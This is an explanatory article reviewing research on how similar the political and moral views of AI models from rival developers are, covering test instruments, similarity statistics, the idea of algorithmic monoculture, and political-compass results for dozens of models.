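# How similar are the values and opinions of AI models from rival developers?

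## What does it mean for rival AI models to share values?

Large language models are programs that answer questions and carry out written requests. Competing companies build the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For several years, researchers have given such models the political quizzes, value surveys and moral problems that pollsters and psychologists give to people, partly to find out how much the answers depend on which company built the model.

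Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, asked eight models from six companies 42 questions about human nature, morality, society and the universe. All eight said that political and economic systems distribute power, resources and opportunities in a systematically unfair way. The other options were that the distribution is generally fair or too arbitrary to show any pattern. The models split on whether the interests of the individual or the community should generally come first when the two conflict. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, the two Chinese models in the group, sided with the community.

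*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) covers flagship models from nine developers, the companies or laboratories that train and release models. These nine are a fair guide to the few rivals that recur in this research. Five are American: OpenAI (GPT, the models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok). DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, are Chinese, Mistral is French, and Cohere is Canadian. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Some developers keep theirs on their own servers, while others, including DeepSeek and Meta, have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

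### Where a model's answers come from

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice usually involves chance, so a model can answer the same question differently on different tries, and this variation is the within-model spread.

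Developers set the function's internal numbers, its parameters, in two stages. During pre-training, they adjust the parameters until the model predicts a huge collection of human writing well. At this stage the model can continue a sermon as easily as an atheist pamphlet, and it has no particular manner of its own. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For Llama 3.1, for instance, Meta trained the model to imitate example answers, kept the answers scored highest by a second model trained on human preferences, and directly adjusted Llama to make preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. At each step somebody decides what a good answer looks like, and those decisions can influence the model's opinions, whether or not anyone intends them to.

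Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, before and after post-training, a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive (in the sense of having purposes). Before post-training, its scores fell within the usual human range on three of the four scales and just under it on "enticing". The post-trained version scored markedly lower on good, safe and alive. Post-training probably caused the drop, since the two versions share their pre-training. But the study compared only one pair of models from one company, so it can't show which part of post-training lowered the scores or whether other companies' post-training has the same effect.

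Nearly all the research on rival developers covers post-trained models, and most of it covers their default answers, meaning those given without an assigned persona, country or political identity to imitate. This restriction matters because assigning a model a role can change its answers. In the Oxford-led study, the single sentence "You are a tax accountant" made the models more approving of hierarchical authority. CivAI's *AI Opinions*, a public demonstration with 20 models, lets visitors assign roles and see how the answers change.

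A model tends to give a default response, but it can produce others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message a grieving person might send: "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about time and healing. A model can write either if asked. Researchers are interested in which one it writes when the user doesn't specify, since most people will never think to.

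### What "values" and "opinions" mean here

An opinion is a position on a particular matter, such as whether a country should keep the death penalty. A value is a more general priority, such as putting the individual before the community. For a model, both words refer to stable patterns in its answers, without implying inner conviction. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use a similar definition of belief, under which a model believes something to the extent that treating the model as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They leave open whether belief in a model involves anything more.

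This definition depends mostly on stability, which researchers can test. The same team asked every model every question ten times. They also reworded the 18 statements in the questionnaire about the world without changing their meaning, and the models' average scores moved by only 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Answers to the 42-question survey were less stable. Two runs of the same model differed on 13% of questions on average, while single runs of two different models differed on 22%. Much of the apparent disagreement between companies' models is therefore variation that also appears when one model is asked twice.

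Stability under repetition is also a fairly weak standard, because a pattern can be reliable within one test and not carry over to another. Barmettler found that models which looked left-leaning on a policy questionnaire moved towards the centre when he had them vote on real Swiss referendums.

### Four families of instrument

Political orientation tests place a respondent on a map. The best known, the Political Compass, has an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. One of its statements is that businesspeople and manufacturers matter more than writers and artists. According to Lott's *About TrackingAI*, his website gives chatbots such statements and four permitted replies, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This is called a forced choice because the model must pick one of the listed options, and here none of them is neutral. If a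 model refuses, the site may score an earlier answer instead. Voting advice questionnaires, which match citizens with candidates, also measure political views, but they ask about concrete policies. The Swiss one that Barmettler used includes a proposal for a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. It also provides a human baseline (people's answers to the same questions), because 184 sitting members of parliament had already filled it in.

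Value surveys are designed to measure broader commitments, and the question about the individual and the community is a typical example. The most widely used is the World Values Survey, which has run in waves across many countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarized its results on two axes that much of the AI research also uses. One axis runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

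Opinion polls cover current issues, with the advantage that pollsters already know how the public divides on them. A standard question is whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues put that question and 29 others to 24 models from eight companies. One of Alibaba's models answered that the death penalty should be abolished because an execution allows no second chance. Hall's team let the models answer at length and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the replies. This is closer to ordinary use than a tick-box question, but it measures how an answer strikes readers, which isn't quite the same as the position it takes.

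In a moral dilemma, a model has to judge a specific case. The classic example is whether a bystander should divert a runaway trolley that will kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. Everyday dilemmas are probably closer to what users ask chatbots, such as whether to give another chance to a friend who treated them unfairly. A model that describes people as basically selfish in other answers might advise caution where another model advises forgiveness.

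The families overlap, and a question's wording can make it unclear whether a model is giving its default answer or playing a role. For example, CivAI's question about the 2024 US presidential election first tells the model that it is an American citizen, so the model votes in that role.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"AI models share the same values" can mean at least three things: most models fall on the same side of the human average (a shared lean), the average positions of different models are close together (a small between-model spread), or models vary less than people do. Headlines tend to conflate the three, which often occur together but don't have to.

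In a hypothetical example, three models and a large group of people rate a proposal from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour), and the people average 50 each time.

| People's ratings | The three models' ratings | What holds |
|---|---|---|
| between 45 and 55 | 10, 25, 40 | Shared lean only |
| between 49 and 51 | 47, 50, 53 | Small between-model spread only |
| between 0 and 100 | 20, 50, 80 | Less variety than people only |

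In the top row, every model is more hostile than the public, but the models differ widely from each other, more than people do. In the middle row, the models nearly agree and have no lean, but the public agrees even more closely. In the bottom row, the models disagree sharply and look uniform only in comparison with the public, whose answers span the whole scale.

All eight models gave the same answer about unjust political systems, but this doesn't show that they lean one way or vary less than people do. Nobody has collected human norms for that survey, and most people might give the same answer. The questionnaire about the world does have norms, from 5,171 adults. On it, the eight models taken together scored below the human average on all four scales and differed from one another less than people do. Even this baseline reflects a particular group, since the adults were volunteers, mostly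 American and English-speaking.

The conclusion can also depend on which people the models are compared with. Barmettler found that models were more alike than politicians of a single party, who have already sorted themselves by opinion. That is a stronger result than finding that models vary less than an entire nation. The models are also not independent respondents, because they learn from overlapping text and by similar methods, so agreement among eight models is weaker evidence than agreement among eight strangers.

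### Why the similarity matters, and the idea of monoculture

Millions of people now take their questions to a handful of models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a worry that the concentration of AI in a few companies will have wider effects on the information people receive. The University of Copenhagen published *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) after a team tested leading chatbots on statements from Danish election questionnaires.

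A dissatisfied user can try another company's product, but whether the advice changes seems to vary. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports a *Washington Post* analysis in which ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments while Gemini offered arguments from both sides. Hall sees an appeal in models with openly different politics, because then no company appears to dictate values to everybody, but he also asks whether it is good for people to choose an AI that tells them what they already believe.

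Academics often call this worry "algorithmic monoculture". The comparison is to farming, where a single pathogen can wipe out a region planted with one crop, and computer security researchers had already used it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) formally models what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Its surprising result is that monoculture can do harm even if nothing causes the shared algorithm to fail.

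In their model two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate according to its ranking. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, whichever firm goes second has to take the algorithm's number two. If the second firm had made its own ranking, it would often have had a different favourite, still available. Write π and σ for two independent rankings of equal accuracy, and π₁ and π₂ for the true worth of the candidates that π puts first and second. A fresh ranking helps the second firm when

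E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0,

that is, when a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second choice even in cases where the other ranking put somebody else on top. The proof needs one more condition, that a firm choosing second does better when its rival ranks less accurately. Given both, however good the firms' own judgment is, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm would be rational to adopt whatever the other did, although the two hires would be worth more in total had both firms declined it.

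In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues worried about how individuals would fare under "outcome homogenization", in which the same people are rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), by Hedden and Raghavan, disputes this concern, although Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves exactly as many people unemployed as a variety of algorithms would. They take more seriously the objection that a monoculture allows too little exploration, so good options that looked poor at first go undiscovered. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found no grave risk to overall welfare in one kind of hiring market.

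Zhang and colleagues applied the term to the values of 21 models, whose replies to everyday requests in English clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner of Inglehart and Welzel's map. This stretches the original meaning, since the rival companies' models give similar replies but do not run the same algorithm. The hiring theorem doesn't apply to values, because it assumes a true ranking of candidates against which a decision can be better or worse, and there is no agreed true ranking of answers on the death penalty. The point about independence still applies. When models have learned from much the same material, a second model's answer is worth less as a second opinion than people might expect from a different company's model.

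## How is the spread between models compared with the spread between people?

A second company's model is useful as a second opinion only if its answers can differ from the first model's. The natural standard for judging how much models differ is how much people differ. The result of that comparison depends on which measure of spread, questions, models and people the researchers choose.

Suppose five models take a test with scores from −10 to 10, and they get −5, −4, −4, −3 and +1. The usual measure of their spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average:

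s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / m ]

Here xᵢ is the score of model i, x̄ is the average score and m is the number of models. The average is −3, and the squared distances from it are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 16. Their mean is 4.4, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 2.1. Most of the spread comes from the last model. Without it, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 0.7.

Now suppose that individuals around the world have a standard deviation of 4 on this test, and that country averages have a standard deviation of 1.5. Country averages lie closer together because averaging cancels out most of the differences between people in the same country. Variances (squared standard deviations) add up, so subtracting the variance of country averages from the worldwide variance gives the variance inside a typical country: 16 − 2.25 = 13.75, which is a standard deviation of 3.7.

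| Human yardstick | Its standard deviation | All five models (2.1) | Without the outlier (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals worldwide | 4.0 | Models narrower | Models narrower |
| Individuals inside one country | 3.7 | Models narrower | Models narrower |
| Country averages | 1.5 | Models wider | Models narrower |

The five models differ from each other less than individuals do but more than countries do, and the second result depends on one outlier. The standard deviation also doesn't show which side of the scale the models are on. Models at 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9 would have the same standard deviation, although they all sit on the other side of the scale.

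### Which people to compare with

Comparing the models' averages with individual people's scores shows whether switching to another company's model changes the answer as much as asking another person would. Individual scores include some noise, which makes people look a little more varied than they are. The spread within a single country is the better comparison for judging whether the available models offer that country's public the range of views it already has.

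Comparing models with country averages shows whether they differ as much as national cultures do, which is an easier standard to meet than differing as much as individuals do. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three collections of survey data, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Models could therefore differ as much as countries do and still not reflect most human disagreement, which is between people in the same country.

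The comparison also depends on the topic. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, by Palikot, Haas and Kryś, used answers from 147,260 people in 88 countries. Religious values, sexuality and beliefs about out-groups varied a lot between countries, while economic values and views on what qualities children should have varied less. A group of models with the same spread on every topic could therefore look less varied than countries on religion and more varied on economics.

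### Answers chosen from a list

Many tests produce choices instead of scores. The simplest measure for these is pairwise agreement, the share of questions on which two respondents choose the same option, averaged over all pairs:

A = average over pairs of (matching answers / questions asked)

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models judged 500 short moral cases. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. These three models agreed with each other 91.2% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. But only three people judged each case, from a pool of five with a broadly Central European background. A more varied group would probably have agreed less, which would have widened the gap between the models' agreement and the people's.

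Pairwise agreement doesn't measure how far apart two answers are, so "agree" and "strongly agree" count as a mismatch, just as "agree" and "strongly disagree" do. It also counts agreement that happens by chance, so two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck between two respondents:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement is pₒ, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each respondent used the options at the same rates but matched them to questions at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is agreement no better than chance. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) gives an example with six questions and three options. One respondent answers 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 and the other answers 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0. They match on five questions, so pₒ is 0.83. Multiplying the two respondents' rates for each option and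 adding the results gives a pₑ of (3/6 × 4/6) + (2/6 × 1/6) + (1/6 × 1/6) = 0.42, so kappa is 0.71.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups:

κ = (P̄ − P̄ₑ) / (1 − P̄ₑ), where P̄ₑ = Σ pₖ²

P̄ is the average pairwise agreement, and pₖ is the share of all answers that went to option k. On the moral cases, Machidon and colleagues calculated 0.815 for the three models and 0.755 for the people, so even after the correction the models were somewhat more alike than the people were.

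Both kappas can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers fall on one option. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which is about extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two sets of ratings for the form of the summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time, but a version of Cohen's kappa was −0.11. The same can easily happen on a values survey. If two models each agree with 95 of 100 statements and reject five, with no statement rejected by both, they match on 90 statements. By chance alone, they would be expected to match on 90.5, so kappa is slightly below zero.

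If all 100 statements expressed progressive views, both models would lean very strongly toward the same answer, and kappa would count nearly all of their agreement as chance. A low kappa by itself is therefore weak evidence that models have different values, and one also needs to check the raw agreement and the wording of the statements.

Neither kappa uses the probabilities behind a model's choices. A model that would keep the death penalty with probability 51% and one that would keep it with probability 49% are almost identical, but their most likely answers differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a similarity measure that uses these probabilities. But its correction for chance depends on how often each model is right, so the measure would need changing before anyone could apply it to opinions.

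Where respondents may tick several options, researchers can use the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of options that both ticked by the number that at least one ticked:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Machidon and colleagues also compared the reasons that models and people gave in everyday moral cases. Overlap is the number of reasons two respondents share, divided by the number of different reasons they give between them. If one says an act was wrong because of harm and disrespect, and another says harm and injustice, their overlap is 1/3. The average overlap was 0.69 for the three frontier models and 0.42 for the people, a much larger difference than in the verdicts themselves. The measure doesn't account for how much weight each reason carried. It also gives low scores to lists of different lengths. A respondent who ticks only harm and one who ticks harm plus three other reasons have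 an overlap of 0.25, although they haven't contradicted each other.

### Whole distributions

An average hides how the answers vary around it. The Wasserstein distance compares two whole distributions by the least effort needed to turn one into the other, as if each were a pile of earth and the effort depended on how much earth had to move and how far. For two bell-shaped distributions on a single scale, it has a simple form:

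W² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

The first term measures the shift between the means, and the second measures the difference in spread. If a model's repeated answers average −4 with a standard deviation of 1, and the public's answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 4, the squared distance is 16 + 9 = 25. W is therefore 5, and the shift accounts for 64% of the squared distance.

With several values measured at once, each μ becomes a list of averages, and each variance becomes a table Σ that also records how the values vary together:

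W² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr[ Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ ]

Tr is the sum of the entries on the table's diagonal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, used this version on 106 models. They put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to each model in 625 different invented situations, and converted the answers into scores on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and power. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their nearest country. About 92% of the squared distance between models and people came from the shift in means, so the finding is mainly about where the models' answers were centred, not how varied they were.

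The total distance doesn't show this distinction, so the split is worth reporting. The formula also assumes that opinions follow a bell curve. A public divided into two opposing camps can have the same mean and variance as one with most people near the middle, and the formula then gives a distance of zero between them.

### Written answers

To compare free text, researchers usually run each answer through a program that turns it into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists:

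cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the numbers, which would be a serious fault on a political map. A model at (−1, −1) is close to the centre and one at (−8, −8) is extreme, but their cosine similarity is 1.

With text, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as a high similarity score. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues argued that models' answers to open-ended requests had become strikingly alike. They compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. They collected pairs of answers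 that differed in this way, and half scored above roughly 0.7. Between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, which Jiang's team had treated as a sign of convergence.

Some of the effect remained, since the original same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. But Jiang's team collected no human answers, so nobody knows whether people given the same requests would have scored much lower.

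Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked similarity scores against human judgment in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Their cosine scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's ratings of how similar two answers were in meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. One pair had a cosine similarity of 0.85, but readers rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5. Even the sentence-by-sentence method could miss a single "not" that reversed an answer's position.

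### Variation inside one model

A model that gives the same answer every time has no within-model spread, but it can still be far from other models. For example, one model could always score −8 and another always +8. Low spread within a model and low spread between models are easy to confuse because researchers describe both as a lack of diversity.

Figures from Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that individual models differ considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 from the human average and Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.608 from it, so the two must be at least 0.897 apart. The average distance between people in the study was 0.527. The researchers also describe models as sharing a narrow core of values, and report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the population of any country. But that result measures how much each model's own answers varied across questions and situations, so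 it doesn't support the claim that models share a core of values.

A statistic called eta squared combines the two kinds of spread. When several models each take a test several times, it gives the share of all the variation in scores that model identity explains:

η² = Σᵢ n(x̄ᵢ − x̄)² / Σᵢ Σₜ (xᵢₜ − x̄)²

Here xᵢₜ is model i's score on run t, x̄ᵢ is that model's average, x̄ is the overall average and n is the number of runs per model. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues gave 26 models three political quizzes ten times each. Eta squared was between 0.88 and 0.96 on every axis.

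Eta squared compares the differences between models with the differences between runs of the same model, so a high value doesn't show that the models were far apart. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the models' averages had a standard deviation of about 1.4. Eta squared was high (0.90) because repeated runs of the same model differed even less, with a typical standard deviation of 0.5. If every model became twice as consistent, eta squared would rise to about 0.97 even if no model's average changed.

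This figure also can't be compared with the corresponding one for people, because ten runs of one model aren't equivalent to ten citizens of one country. In the invented example, country explains 2.25/16, or 14%, of the variation between individuals, but that doesn't mean models are more distinct than countries.

Qiu and colleagues measured the two kinds of distance separately and then put them on a common scale:

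N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

D_within is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same request, D_between is the distance between answers from different models, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random from all models and requests. N is (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within), so it equals 1 when switching models changes the answer no more than asking the same model again. Measured with embeddings, D_within was 0.101, D_between was 0.176 and D_random was 0.895, which gives an N of 0.91. N was only 0.34 on a measure of shared wording, which suggests that the models said similar things in different words. Because N can rise just because individual models become less consistent, the team used the separate distances to study changes over time.

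### Questions, refusals and neutral answers

A researcher can produce almost any level of agreement by choosing the questions. Suppose two models always agree on easy questions and agree half the time on contested ones. A test with 30 easy questions and 10 contested ones gives 87.5% agreement, while a test with 10 easy questions and 30 contested ones gives 62.5%.

In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly replied that time is a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried twelve topics fixed in advance. Answers about time were the third least varied when pooled across all the models, so the example made models look more alike than most other topics would have.

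Researchers can also select cases for good reasons. Machidon and colleagues chose their 500 cases from a larger collection, keeping those that were clearly written and depended on moral considerations. Clear writing probably raises agreement, while removing cases that common sense could settle probably lowers it, so the net effect is hard to guess.

Giving people and models the same questions helps, but the choice of questions can still skew the comparison. Pollsters tend to ask about matters that divide the public, which makes the spread between people wide. Models might be divided over matters that pollsters rarely ask about.

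Refusals and neutral answers can make models look closer than their other answers suggest. If a researcher scores them as zero, a model's position moves toward zero in proportion to how often it gives them. Two models at −6 and +6 that each decline half the questions end up at −3 and +3, half as far apart. Similarly, if two models refuse the same 40 questions out of 100 and agree on half of the other 60, their agreement is 70% with refusals counted as matches and 50% with refusals excluded. Excluding refusals can also skew the comparison, because the remaining questions may be the less controversial ones.

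Researchers can instead discourage neutral answers. On the two of their quizzes that allow such answers, Sakhawat and colleagues told the models to choose neutral only if they could not reasonably evaluate a statement. This keeps models from gathering in the middle, but it may also turn indifference into an apparent opinion. A fair human baseline would need the same instruction. (Other changes of wording can move scores as well.)

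### How many models are there?

Companies release their models in several sizes and update them often, so a long list of models can represent few independent decisions. In the invented example, adding six more versions of a model that scores −4 brings the total to eleven models and cuts the standard deviation from 2.1 to 1.5. The spread between models would then be no wider than the spread between countries, even though none of the original models' scores had changed.

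The lists of models in actual studies are often lopsided in this way. Six of the twelve closed models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues list individually are versions of GPT. Those six lie between 0.95 and 1.14 from the human average, while the other six range from 0.54 to 1.51. Models with different names can also share an origin. The four open-weight models in the study by Machidon and colleagues are two sizes of Google's Gemma and two Slovene-centred models based on the Gemma family.

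Eight of the 26 models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested came from OpenAI and four from Meta. Averaging their published scores by developer, so that each of the 14 developers counts equally, barely changes the standard deviation on the economic axis (from 1.4 to 1.3) but moves the overall average from −3.7 to −3.1. Counting every version separately therefore makes the shared lean look stronger. However, OpenAI's models ranged from −2.8 to −5.9, so treating them as a single model would lose information.

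## Where do models land on political orientation tests?

On the Political Compass, 26 models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis, well to the left of the test's zero, and −4.3 on the social axis, on the libertarian side. Other studies that use the Compass have had similar results, and that AI models are "left-libertarian" is probably the best-known finding about their politics. This finding is based on distance from zero, so it matters how the tests calculate scores and who decided where zero should be.

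### How the tests turn answers into coordinates

SapplyValues, a free online quiz, has the simplest scoring. It has 46 statements, and each belongs to one of three axes: economic, authority or cultural. "Strongly agree" is worth 1, "agree" 0.5, "neutral" 0, "disagree" −0.5 and "strongly disagree" −1. The score on an axis is

score = 10 × Σ dᵢaᵢ / n

Here aᵢ is the value of answer i, and n is the number of statements on the axis. On the economic axis, dᵢ is +1 if agreeing with the statement is a right-wing answer and −1 if it is a left-wing one. Scores therefore run from −10 to 10.

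A respondent who takes the left's side on all 15 economic statements scores −5 if they never answer "strongly" and −10 if they always do. The score mixes what someone thinks with how emphatically they put it, so a model that avoids "strongly" will look like a moderate.

8Values has 70 statements and four axes: equality against markets, the world against the nation, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. One statement can count towards several axes. Scores run from 0 to 100:

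score = 100 × (M + S) / 2M

S is the weighted sum of the answers and M is the largest sum possible, so 50 is the middle.

The Political Compass has 62 statements. Its makers don't publish the scoring, so Sakhawat and colleagues entered the models' answers on the official website and recorded the results.

On SapplyValues and 8Values, respondents land in the middle when their answers in the two directions cancel out, so the location of the middle depends on which statements the test includes. One SapplyValues statement is that economic inequality in the world is too high, which plenty of conservatives might accept. Another is that the state should nationalize all industry and the banks, which many social democrats would reject. If a milder statement replaced the one on nationalization, anyone who went from "disagree" to "agree" would move 0.67 points to the left without changing their views.

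### Eleven tests and 24 models

The usual starting point for this research is *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024). Rozado gave 24 conversational models 11 tests, ten times each, between December 2023 and January 2024. He presented each statement separately, in randomly varied wording, and used GPT-3.5 to match the reply to one of the permitted answers. About a third of GPT-4's replies were unusable, mostly statements that it had no political preferences. When a reply was unusable, he asked again, up to ten times.

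On the Compass, the models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social axis, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.6. Sakhawat's team later got almost the same averages and a similar spread from a newer set of models.

Most of Rozado's other tests also put the models left of centre, but the Nolan Test didn't. Like the World's Smallest Political Quiz, it scores economic and personal freedom from 0 to 100. On the quiz, the models averaged 33 for economic freedom and 71 for personal freedom, and most fell in the progressive part of the chart. On the Nolan Test, their economic average was not significantly different from 50 and their personal average was only 57, so most of them came out as centrists. Both tests were given to the same models and nominally measure the same two dimensions, so the difference must come from the statements and the scoring.

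Rozado compared the models with each test's neutral point, not with people. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* a year later, Rozado (2025) acknowledged that such tests have calibration biases. He combined three of them with three measures based on free writing and ranked 20 models by slant. An early version of xAI's Grok was the second least slanted, although it still leaned left. In a later update using four tests, he found that the newest models were still left of centre, with Grok 3 closest to the centre on average.

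### Twenty-five models in one quadrant

Sakhawat and colleagues found that 25 of their 26 models fall in the Compass's libertarian-left quadrant, which is 96.2%, though they report 96.3%. The exception is Cohere's Command R, which is on the economic left but slightly on the authoritarian side of the social axis, at +0.6.

The models had little room to avoid a position because the instructions required them to reply with only a code for one of the listed answers. In a less restrictive setting, when Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

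The study's results map shows 33 points, although only 26 models are mentioned in the text. The other seven points come from a second experiment, in which seven models took each quiz ten times, with a slightly different instruction each time, such as "State your opinion" or "Give your verdict". Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick were in both experiments, so the 33 points represent at most 31 models. Including all 33 points lowers the libertarian-left share to 93.9%, because the second experiment included Grok 4.1 Fast, the only model on the map on the economic right, at +3.0.

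In that experiment, the choice of model explained 96% to 99% of the variation in scores on eight of the nine axes, while the wording of the instruction explained at most 2%. On the ninth, SapplyValues' authority axis, the choice of model explained 73%. Like the similar figures for repeated runs, these results show stable differences between the models. Much of the difference on the economic axis is due to Grok 4.1 Fast. The standard deviation of the seven models' average scores on that axis is 2.9, and it falls to 1.2 when Grok is excluded.

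A stable score can still depend on the method. In a side experiment, the team scored Llama 3 8B by the probability it gave to each permitted answer, without having it write one. That put the model at −1.0 on the economic axis and −1.3 on the social axis. Its written answers had put it at −3.7 and −3.9. (Larger changes to the question than the ones tested here can move scores too.)

### What "libertarian" means

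The "left" half of the label is better supported than the "libertarian" half. Across the 26 models, the economic axes of the Compass and SapplyValues had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. In the seven-model experiment the correlation was 0.91, though it was probably raised by Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored far from the other models.

The Compass's social axis had a correlation of only 0.05 with SapplyValues' authority axis, but −0.64 with its cultural axis. The models the Compass rates as most libertarian therefore tend to be the most culturally progressive. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that, for AI models, the Compass's social axis mainly tracks cultural progressivism and hardly tracks views on authority.

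The tests' statements make this plausible. Those on the Compass cover whether good parents sometimes have to spank their children, whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral and whether abstract art counts as art. Those on SapplyValues' authority axis cover whether society needs structure and bureaucracy and whether people are freer when government is smaller. A model that favors state regulation of companies may well agree that society needs bureaucracy, which SapplyValues scores as an authoritarian answer.

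But the conclusion is too strong, because 8Values also has an axis from liberty to authority. The 26 models' published averages give a correlation of about 0.8 between that axis and the Compass's social axis when both are scored in the same direction. The Compass's social axis is therefore similar to one quiz's measure of authority but almost unrelated to another's.

The table sorts the same 26 models by their published averages on each test to show how this affects the headline result. For 8Values, it uses the equality and liberty axes.

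| Test | Libertarian left | Authoritarian left | Libertarian right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| 8Values | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| SapplyValues | 4 | 21 | 1 |

On SapplyValues, only four of the 26 models are left-libertarian. Another 21 are on the authoritarian side, but none by more than 2.2 points, which is too little to call them authoritarian. There is little more reason to call them libertarian based on the Compass alone. The models are consistently on the economic left across the tests, except Grok 4 on 8Values and SapplyValues.

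### Role-play instead of a quiz

Quizzes have models judge statements in isolation, but people seldom use chatbots that way. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, each with four stages of rising pressure. In one scenario, the police install AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue. Next, crime drops, but the character gets a warning for a minor infraction. Finally, the system flags the character by mistake, and the police interrogate the character. At each stage, the model writes its private thoughts and its response. Afterwards, it drops the role and reflects on what it valued.

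Other AI models act as judges and rate the text from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five of which the researchers class as liberal and five as conservative. The overall score is

score = Σ wⱼ(rⱼ − 10)

where rⱼ is the rating on trait j and wⱼ is the trait's weight, positive for liberal traits and negative for conservative ones. The scale runs from −100 to +100, and here, unlike on the Compass, positive numbers mean left.

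In the March 2026 version, Grok 4.1 scored −22.7 and the seven other models scored between +19 and +39. In a revised version, which averages scores from three judges, Grok scored −17.8 and the others between +14 and +28. The revision also replaced the GPT and Gemini models with newer ones, so the change of judges can't explain every difference. A third figure for Grok, −7.8, has a standard deviation of 30.8 and is not significantly different from zero. The evidence that Grok differs from the other models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leans right.

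Zero is also a poor marker of neutrality on this scale. The judges gave a deliberately balanced control reply a score of +15.5, which is higher than Gemini's score in the revised version. This is probably in part because the scale counts "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal and "moral certainty" as conservative. A reply rated 20 for nuance, 0 for certainty and 10 for everything else would score +18.75 even if it had no political content. Grok's high rating for moral certainty, a trait that people of any politics can have, accounts for 7.9 of the 17.8 points that put it on the right.

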